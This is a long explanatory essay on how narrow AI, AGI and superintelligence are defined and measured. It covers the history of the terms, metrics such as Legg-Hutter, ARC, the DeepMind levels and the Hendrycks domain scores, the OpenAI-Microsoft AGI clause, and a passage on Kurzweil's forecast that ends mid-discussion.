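# Narrow, general and superintelligent AI: the distinctions, whether general AI is near, and what they mean for military rules

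## What "narrow", "general" and "superintelligent" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of machines that do things that require intelligence when people do them, such as playing chess or holding a conversation. Writers commonly sort these machines into three kinds. A narrow AI is built or trained for one kind of task and cannot apply its skill to other kinds. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be able to learn and do most of the cognitive tasks that people can. A superintelligence would far exceed people in practically every domain of thought. Narrow systems have existed for decades. Whether AGI exists is disputed, partly because there is no agreed threshold for it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with the release of its model Astra in September 2026. George Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is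 imminent* (2026) that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

Chess and Shogi, its Japanese relative, illustrate the difference between narrow and general. A person who knows chess can use some of the same habits in Shogi, such as looking several moves ahead and guarding the king. A chess program, however strong, cannot play Shogi until a programmer adds the new board and pieces and reworks how it judges a position. The programmer will probably reuse ideas from the chess version, but the program cannot do this itself, so any generality lies in the programmer.

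The example is a little dated. In 2017 the company DeepMind showed that one learning program, AlphaZero, could master chess, shogi and Go, with less of the work left to the programmer. But the program had to learn each game from scratch, and the network trained on chess was no use at shogi.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes narrow from general AI in much the same way. A chess program, for example, cannot see or solve algebra problems. He describes AGI as the attempt to produce a single system that does most or all of the narrow tasks "in a coordinated fashion". A laptop with a chess program, a translation program and a route planner can do three tasks but lacks this coordination, because nothing in the chess program helps with the translating.

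### Where the words came from

The idea at the far end of the scale is the oldest of the three. The British mathematician Irving John Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". That is a very high bar, since it takes in every intellectual activity and measures each against the cleverest person. (Good also noted that designing machines is one of those activities, so that such a machine could design better ones, an argument that needs a section of its own.)

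In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) distinguished "weak" from "strong" AI, terms that later writers borrowed for a purpose he did not have in mind. Weak AI is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because it lets researchers state and test hypotheses precisely. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program is a mind, that it literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them too.

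Searle accepted weak AI and attacked strong AI. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about restaurant stories. If a story says that a man ordered a hamburger, got it burnt to a crisp and stormed out without paying, people infer that he didn't eat it. Schank's program could make inferences of this kind. Searle imagined himself alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English for matching symbols to other symbols. With practice, he gives answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He concluded that a computer running the same rules doesn't understand Chinese either. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and the symbols and still not understand Chinese.

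Philosophers still argue about whether Searle was right, but his argument does not depend on how broad a system's abilities are. People made the strong claim for Schank's program, which was very narrow and dealt only with restaurants. Searle thought his reasoning applied equally to any computer program, including one with the full range of human abilities. So "weak AI" in his sense does not mean narrow AI, and showing that a machine was fully general would not answer his question.

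The phrase "artificial general intelligence" dates back to at least 1997, when Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. The paper argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for deterrence to hold. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include managing a mine, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. The definition depends on whether a machine can take over a person's work. Gubrud added that such systems need not be "conscious" or have any other ability their work does not require.

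The usual definition of superintelligence dates from the same year. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", expressly including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He left open what such an intellect would consist of, and a version that Bostrom (1997) dated December 10 of that year allows for a digital computer, a set of networked computers or even cultured brain tissue. His definition is close to Good's, but it relaxes "all" to "practically every", so applying it doesn't require checking every obscure skill.

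Gubrud's phrase did not catch on at the time, and the people who later made it common came up with it independently. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". He knew the title would annoy people because, as he put it in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense". He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm but found nothing he liked more. He remembers the book coming out in 2005, but the publisher's record for *Artificial General Intelligence* dates the hardcover to November 2006. He learned of Gubrud's earlier use only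 some years later.

The main alternative to "AGI" was "strong AI". Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), used it for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI and contrasted it with "narrow AI". Goertzel objected first that the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", and he thought it needlessly insulting to call existing systems weak when one of them, IBM's Deep Blue, played chess rather well. Kurzweil avoided the insult by using "narrow" instead, but "strong" and "narrow" are not natural opposites. Second, philosophers already used "strong AI" in Searle's sense, for a thesis about minds, which made it a poor label for a range of abilities.

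He also distinguishes AGI from "human-level AI". He used both terms in the title of *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), which would be redundant if they meant the same thing. He argues that generality comes in degrees and does not have to be measured against people. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he told Musser. In the 2011 post, he wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will solve some kinds of problem better than others, but one system can be more general than another. He had formally separated the generality of an intelligence from its degree in a 2010 conference paper. A system might then be quite general but well below human ability, or general in a way so unlike ours that we would learn little by comparing it with people.

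Goertzel admitted that the name he chose had faults. The word "intelligence" troubled him most, with some reason, since Legg and a colleague had collected more than 70 definitions of it. But the name was useful. He recalls that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for a "nutcase", and researchers who wanted to build them needed a shared name for their work. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, an overview of the field, lists books and meetings from the following decade through which general-purpose AI became less taboo, though still far from popular.

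### Breadth, level, autonomy and consciousness

As the terms spread, their meanings began to overlap. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, defines "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains, and also calls it "strong AI". By that definition, a machine that only matched people at everything would not be AGI. Mixing the terms is common outside the armed forces too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul.

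These usages mix four distinct properties: how many kinds of task a system can do (breadth), how well it does them (level), how much it may do without supervision (autonomy), and whether it has any subjective experience (consciousness). Each can occur without the other three.

Musser uses a pocket calculator as his example of a machine that is superhuman but narrow, because no person can match it at long division and it can do nothing outside arithmetic. His example of breadth is the first large language models, programs trained on text, which were barely articulate but would attempt almost any task a user could put into words.

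Autonomy needs neither. A thermostat can run a house's heating for years with nobody watching it, and a photoelectric cell can open a shop door without human help. Both examples come from Searle, who used them because people say that a door "knows" when to open without meaning much by it. There is no machine that people generally agree is conscious, so a newborn baby is a better example of consciousness without the rest. It presumably feels hunger and pain, but it can perform hardly any tasks and can't safely be left unsupervised.

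Autonomy also differs from the others in that it is partly a matter of permission. Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a five-step scale of autonomy, which A Medley of Potpourri's *Artificial general intelligence* (2026) lists as tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. The scale runs from a tool, which humans fully control, to an agent, which is fully autonomous. The same program can be at either end. An email program is a tool if a person reads each draft before it goes out. If the owner lets it send the emails itself, it is much closer to an agent, even though its abilities have not changed.

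A common mistake is to treat consciousness as a requirement for the other three. Gubrud ruled that out in his definition, and Searle's argument, if it is sound, also suggests that it isn't required. The man in Searle's room gives perfect answers without understanding them, so a machine could presumably do every job a person does without understanding any of them. Understanding is not quite the same as experience, but people who ask whether AGI "really thinks" tend to mean one or the other. We can judge what a machine can do, or whether it could take over someone's work, without deciding whether it has either.

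### Why language models do not fit the sorting

For most of the history of AI, the division between narrow and general was easy to apply because every working system was plainly narrow. Large language models made it harder. A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. Engineers train it to predict the next word or word fragment in enormous amounts of text, adjusting the numbers slightly after each guess to make the right continuation more probable. The trained model then writes an answer one word or fragment at a time. Companies usually train it further on examples and ratings of good replies, so that it follows instructions rather than simply continuing the text.

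A language model is narrow in how it is made, because it has one training task, just as a chess engine does. But its uses are broad. The same model can translate a letter, summarise a contract, write a computer program and suggest what to cook, and nobody listed those uses in advance. Agüera y Arcas attributes this breadth to the special nature of predicting text. To guess the next word of an arbitrary passage well, a model has to learn grammar and also a great deal about the world the passage describes. He suggests that language may be "AGI-complete", meaning that a system which masters it also gains a much wider capacity. Musser notes that people are different, since patients who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas sees no such clean separation in the models. In a 2023 essay, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI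 had already arrived. Their reason was that the models of that year could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

Chess and Shogi show why this did not settle the matter. A language model can answer questions about Shogi without a programmer's help, but its training text included books on both games. We therefore can't tell from the answer alone whether the model carried something over from one game to the other, which the chess program could not do, or had simply read about both. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has a related complaint. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet, and that it would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. Agüera y Arcas judges generality by how many things a system can do, while Bach judges it by how little the system needs in order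 to learn a new one. Both are reasonable readings of "general", and a language model does much better on the first than on the second.

Narrow systems fail predictably, outside their field, while language models can fail at tasks closely related to ones they do well. Models of 2023 and 2024 could write a passable sonnet and then miscount the letters in one of its words, which a seven-year-old could do correctly. They made this mistake because they receive text in fragments of several letters and don't see the spelling directly, but it still makes them hard to classify as either narrow or general. Human abilities tend to come in a familiar order, so someone who can draft a contract can surely count letters, but that inference does not hold for these models.

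One response is to score a system on many abilities instead of asking whether or not it is general. Fortune (2026) reported that a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety divided general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and gave OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, an overall score of 57%. Others kept giving yes-or-no answers. According to A Medley of Potpourri, by December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that "we built AGIs" and that the field should move on to defining superintelligence. Nine months later, his company said that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with Astra.

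## How researchers have tried to measure generality

Hendrycks's team and Altman could agree on what the models could do and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived, because they had different ideas of what to measure. Five proposals cover most of the approaches to measuring generality. They require different evidence and produce different kinds of result: a number that nobody can calculate, a rate of learning, a cell in a grid, a percentage, and a yes or no.

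### Adding up every possible task

The most ambitious proposal came from Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and his colleague Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) first defines intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to those actions with observations and a reward. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads, winning the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess. Almost any test can take this form, including a chess match or a school exam.

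Legg and Hutter then add up the agent's performance in every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E

Here π is the agent and μ is a single environment. E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its weighted expected rewards across all the environments in E.

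Some unequal weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

The formula ranks simple programs sensibly. Deep Blue does extremely well at chess, but chess has a tiny weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue gets very little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter conclude that it would score below a crude learner that records which action has worked best after each observation and tries a random action one time in ten. This learner isn't much good at anything, but it gets some reward in a great many simple environments. A version that also plans two steps ahead would score higher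 still, because it would sometimes give up a small reward now for a bigger one on the next turn.

But nobody can calculate the score. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that does a job, you have to rule out all the shorter ones, and there is no general method for working out which of those will ever finish running. You can keep finding shorter programs, but you can't know how close you are to the shortest. Legg and Hutter suggested generating environments at random, testing the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on building a usable test and warned that it was not straightforward.

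The score also depends on the "reference machine", roughly the programming language used to measure the length of programs. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, but each added bit halves a weight. If a single bit meant "play chess" in some language, chess would have a weight of one half and Deep Blue would appear highly intelligent. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But they concede that changing the machine can change how agents rank, and that nobody has found an elegant way to avoid this.

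Some critics reject the weighting altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but objects to the appeal to Occam's razor. The formula is now used mainly to define what progress would mean. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for instance, describes advances in AI as increases in an agent's "hypothetical" Legg-Hutter score.

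### Learning speed instead of skill

Most AI tests measure what a system can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills, and that the skills are only its product. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), his reason was that a developer can produce skill with enough training data, so skill doesn't imply any general capacity to reason.

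*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion of the idea, quotes Chollet's list of what such a measure must take into account: scope, generalization difficulty, priors and experience. Scope is the range of tasks under consideration. Generalization difficulty is how far the situations in the test differ from those the system learned from. Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, including anything a programmer built in, and experience is what it took in while learning. Leaving out its weights, the core of Chollet's formula for a single task is

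generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the full measure averages this over the tasks in scope. Suppose that two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. A test of skill can't separate them, while Chollet's measure puts the first far ahead. An ordinary chess program does badly on it because so much of its skill came from the programmer.

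This is difficult to apply to a language model, because someone would have to quantify how much of the relevant material was already in its enormous training text. The formal version also relies on algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that includes Kolmogorov complexity, so it cannot be calculated exactly either.

Chollet therefore also proposed a practical test, a set of puzzles known as ARC. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a recent version, which measures efficiency by the number of moves a system needs to solve an environment it has never seen. A system beats the test if it is at least as efficient as people, averaged over environments that the makers keep private. Counting moves makes it easy to compare people with machines, but it leaves out the calculation a system does before each move, even if that takes an hour, and a measure of efficiency might naturally include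 it.

Legg and Hutter had already argued that a measure of intelligence should ignore the resources an agent uses. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not make us think it more intelligent than the person. That seems right about brain size and computing power, but it doesn't address Chollet's main point. If the rat needed a thousand lessons to learn what a person learns in one, we surely would think it less intelligent. Legg and Hutter's own score reflects this, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards while it learns.

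### A grid of levels

Neither formula helps much in deciding whether a particular product counts as AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) offered a classification instead in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI". They reviewed nine earlier definitions and concluded that a good one should judge what a system can do, not how it works internally, and should not require the system to have been deployed. In their view, being able to do physical tasks makes a system more general but is not necessary for AGI. A system does need to be able to learn new skills and, relatedly, to know when to ask a person for help.

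Their grid sets performance against breadth. The examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | Not yet achieved |
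| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen | Not yet achieved |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Not yet achieved (superintelligence) |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in it. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The language models of 2023 could write short essays at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues placed them at Emerging for most tasks, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall. The grid also lists the best language models as Competent Narrow AI for the subset of tasks they did well. This double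 listing may be why *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the framework did not class them as AGI at any level, although the grid lists them as Emerging AGI.

Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI, the second level, best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, while OpenAI's definition better fits Exceptional AGI, the fourth. Two people can therefore use the grid correctly and still disagree about when AGI arrives because they have different levels in mind.

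The performance scale has six steps but the breadth scale has only two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed five levels of generality instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that the grid treats a system as either narrow or general. The objection is fair, because the grid's inventors wanted it to describe a path to AGI.

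A larger difficulty is that researchers have not agreed on which tasks to test. "Most cognitive tasks" could mean most tasks in a school curriculum or most tasks in an office, and a percentile means little until a suitable group of people has done the same tasks. Morris and colleagues said that classifying systems unambiguously would require a standard set of tasks, which did not exist. When Google researchers returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), they found that existing tests still did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. They proposed a taxonomy of the mental abilities that an AGI should match.

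### Ten domains from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It bases its list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychometrics, the science of testing people's minds. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that one standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

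Each of the remaining ten domains is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
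| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from pictures and sound, on which GPT-4 had scored nothing. Another 13 came from reasoning and mathematics. Scores for speed and the two kinds of long-term memory, storage and retrieval, did not improve. The storage tests check whether a system retains what it has recently learned, such as a user's grocery list or the ending of yesterday's draft of a novel. Neither model had any appreciable ability to do this. The retrieval score is lower because the models make things up, for example when someone asks about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never took place.

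Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade the results by hand. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but it also means that two careful graders could reach different totals. No scores for 2026 models appear to have been published, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still uses the original table. The 57% is the score of a model released in August 2025, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a measure of AI today.

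The equal weights are open to argument. For instance, a pleasant and responsive speaking voice is worth 3 points, as much as remembering the gist of stories, films and past events. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to give priority to breadth, and accept that other schemes would be reasonable.

### What an average hides

Adding up the domains raises a more serious problem, because a high total can hide a severe weakness. A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in long-term memory storage would average 900 ÷ 10, or 90%, even though it would start each day with no memory of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues give nearly the same example and recommend publishing the score for each domain as well as the total.

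Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. He considers several ways of combining the scores that allow less of this. The strictest takes the minimum, which gives our imagined system 0. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is also 0 because one score is zero. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, is harsher than the geometric mean and also approaches 0 as any one score does.

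These alternatives are too sensitive to scores near zero, where tests are least reliable. If the system's memory score rises from 0% to 1%, its average rises only from 90% to 90.1%, but its geometric mean jumps from 0% to 63%. The result then depends heavily on whether an examiner detects any memory ability at all.

Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but the true figure must be 0 because one of the model's scores is zero. He replaces each zero with 10^(−6) to stop it from making the whole mean zero. Using a number a thousand times smaller would have halved the result.

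His preferred measure averages a range of means, from the ordinary one to the harmonic. It gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%, compared with 27% and 58% by the ordinary average (his 58% is one point above the published total of 57%). His criticism of the ordinary average is sound, because some abilities are useless without others. But choosing the range is as much a matter of judgement as choosing equal weights, so there is no more reason to treat 24% than 57% as the true measure of how close GPT-5 is to AGI. For most purposes the ten separate scores are more informative than either figure.

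### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition would require a list of the work people pay for and evidence that machines do most of it better without much supervision. It gives a yes-or-no answer. Morris and colleagues liked the focus on results but noted that some signs of intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear economic value. A system might also be able to do valuable work but never be used for it, for legal or social reasons.

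OpenAI's charter doesn't say whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues took the company's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a hint that it doesn't, but if plumbing and nursing are included, the definition is much harder to meet. The standard can also change, because once a machine does a job very cheaply, that job makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work and doing it counts for less.

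For several years, a good deal of money depended on this definition. Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019, and their contract contained an "AGI clause". The clause would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology if OpenAI created AGI, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), which quotes the charter's definition almost word for word. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to conclude that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft had a commercial reason to disagree. The two companies had also reportedly treated AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject that definition because the iPhone has generated billions without being intelligent.

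The companies removed the clause in April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, however far the technology advances. The Irish Times describes the licence as continuing after that year. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, and may sell its products through other cloud companies. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause. OpenAI's statement in September that AGI may have arrived with Astra therefore did not threaten Microsoft's access.

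### One system under five definitions

We can see where the definitions disagree by assuming three more things about the forgetful system. Within a single session, it does most desk work better than 95% of the people trained for it. It can work out an unfamiliar game but needs five times as many moves as a person. Its maker does not yet sell it.

Legg and Hutter's formula would probably give the system a high score compared with today's programs. The system would lose some reward on tasks where a clue matters long after it appears, but we can't say how much. The formula also has no threshold for AGI, so no score could settle whether the system qualifies. Chollet's approach counts against the system because it learns about a fifth as efficiently as humans. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the system scores 90% and is not AGI, which requires 100%.

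On Morris and colleagues' grid, the system performs at the Expert level on most tasks, and the fact that nobody can buy it doesn't affect its rating. But a general system must be able to learn new skills, and this one forgets them when the session ends. One assessor might therefore call it Expert AGI, while another might say that it hasn't really learned anything.

Whether the system meets OpenAI's definition depends on how much paid work a person could do with no memory of the day before. A translator of short documents could probably manage, but a lawyer two years into a case could not without very good notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", meaning the use of a strength to cover for a missing ability, and think they create an illusion of generality. An employer might not care, as long as the case was won. The system plainly fails the $100 billion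 version of the definition, because it hasn't earned anything.

Now suppose an engineer gives it a perfect long-term memory and changes nothing else. It then meets Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, counts as Expert AGI on the grid, and probably passes OpenAI's test. It still falls short of Chollet's standard because it needs as many moves as before to learn a new game.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tried a similar exercise on a real claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a definition based purely on performance, but failed under Morris and colleagues' levels, Hendrycks and colleagues' domains and Chollet's efficiency. Under the economic definition, it could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing workers. He chose the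 definitions and did the scoring himself, and his evidence comes from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may not hold for newer systems. But his general conclusion seems right. The levels, the domains and Chollet's efficiency measure three different quantities, so more data on what a system can do will not make them converge.

### Whether anything is general

All five proposals assume that generality exists. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that it does. He argued in late 2025 that human intelligence is highly specialised. In his view, evolution made people good at moving through the physical world and dealing with one another, but they are poor at chess, as computers have shown. People think their intelligence is general, he argued, only because they judge it by the problems they can conceive of.

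Ten squares, each black or white, can form 1,024 patterns. There are 2^1024 ways to sort those patterns into two groups, a number with more than 300 digits. Even for a picture this small, no brain could learn more than a tiny fraction of the sortings. A related result, the "no free lunch" theorem, shows that no learning method is better on average than any other if we give every possible problem equal weight.

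Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also cited chess as evidence of human generality, since people who evolved to hunt and gather invented it.

A claim about what is possible "in principle" leaves out limits on time and memory, and without those limits even a very simple computer can compute anything computable. The better answer to LeCun is that nearly all of the 2^1024 sortings have no pattern, and nobody minds being unable to learn them. Legg and Hutter's formula gives such problems almost no weight, which is why the theorem doesn't apply to it. Even so, they doubted that people would score especially well on it, because so much of the brain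 is devoted to the senses. Their view is close to LeCun's, and to Goertzel's view that no real system is ever totally general.

LeCun said that the dispute was largely about vocabulary, and he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He is right that the word often has that meaning. Morris and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues and OpenAI all measure machines against people, on tasks that people perform or value. Generality in this sense is relative to a list of tasks, but it is still a coherent idea, just as doctors can measure physical fitness even though it is relative to what human bodies do.

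Whether a single number can describe generality is partly an empirical question. It works tolerably well for people because, as Fourati notes, someone who does well in one broad domain tends to do well in the others. Something similar is true across AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found many capabilities closely correlated with the amount of computing used in training. But this correlation shows only that a model which is better at one thing is usually better at others too, not that any model has the balance of abilities a person has. GPT-5 clearly lacked that balance, since it got full marks in mathematics and none for forming long-term memories.

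## Kurzweil's forecast, McDermott's objections and Goertzel's critique

The best-known forecast of when machines will match people, which Ray Kurzweil made in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), predates all five of these proposals. He did not need a measure of generality because he expected engineers to copy the human brain in software, and a faithful copy would be as general as the person it came from. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, attacked the argument the following year in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (McDermott, 2006). Goertzel then defended Kurzweil against McDermott in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, but criticised Kurzweil on other grounds.

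Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected the singularity around 2045, and defined it as a period when technology changes so fast that human life is "irreversibly transformed". *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* objects that this definition is vaguer than the older one, the arrival of a superintelligence that makes the future unpredictable. Kurzweil's definition is also harder to check, because he didn't specify how fast technology must change.

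### How Kurzweil reached 2029

Kurzweil began with the falling price of computing. In his book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he reports that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2005. He attributes this acceleration to people using their existing knowledge and computers to design better computers.

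He sets this out in a simple model. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge then grows exponentially, which means that it always takes the same time to double. But Kurzweil's data show the doubling time getting shorter, so he adds a third quantity, the resources that the world devotes to computing. He assumes that these also grow exponentially, as c₃e^(c₄t), and multiplies the growth of knowledge by them. The solution is a double exponential, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially:

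W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t))

Here t is time, and W₀ and the c's are constants. The algebra is correct, but the model assumes most of what it is meant to explain. An engineer whose computer is twice as fast may not learn twice as much in a year, and the easiest discoveries tend to come first.

Kurzweil next estimated how much computing a brain does. His main figure was 10^16 calculations per second, which he thought would be enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. Simulating the neurons themselves would take 10^19, which he got by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 10^3 connections each, 10^2 signals per second through each connection and 10^3 calculations per signal. He used the lower figure, and by his curve $1,000 would buy that much computing in about 2023.

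That prediction was too optimistic. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for about $1,600, does roughly 8 × 10^13 ordinary 32-bit calculations per second, or 5 × 10^13 for $1,000. That is about a two-hundredth of what Kurzweil predicted. The card is much faster at the less precise arithmetic that language models can use, but it still falls short.

In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, his 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil called fast hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. He expected the software to come from studying the brain. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, he expected it in time because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, databases of scans and models were growing about as fast, and researchers were quickly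 turning the data into working models.

Kurzweil cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. Software that used these models could pick out one speaker against background noise. *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (Chao and Aggarwal, 2006), a set of notes on a talk Kurzweil gave to AI researchers, also mentions a simulation of the cerebellum with more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 connections. This work was real progress, but by Kurzweil's own count the whole brain has about ten million times as many neurons as that simulation.

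He also argued in the talk that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the human genome, once compressed, takes up only 30 to 100 million bytes, less than many phone apps. But a genome is more like a recipe than a blueprint. To get from the genome to a working brain, engineers would also have to know how an embryo grows one. The genome also doesn't contain anything that the person later learns.

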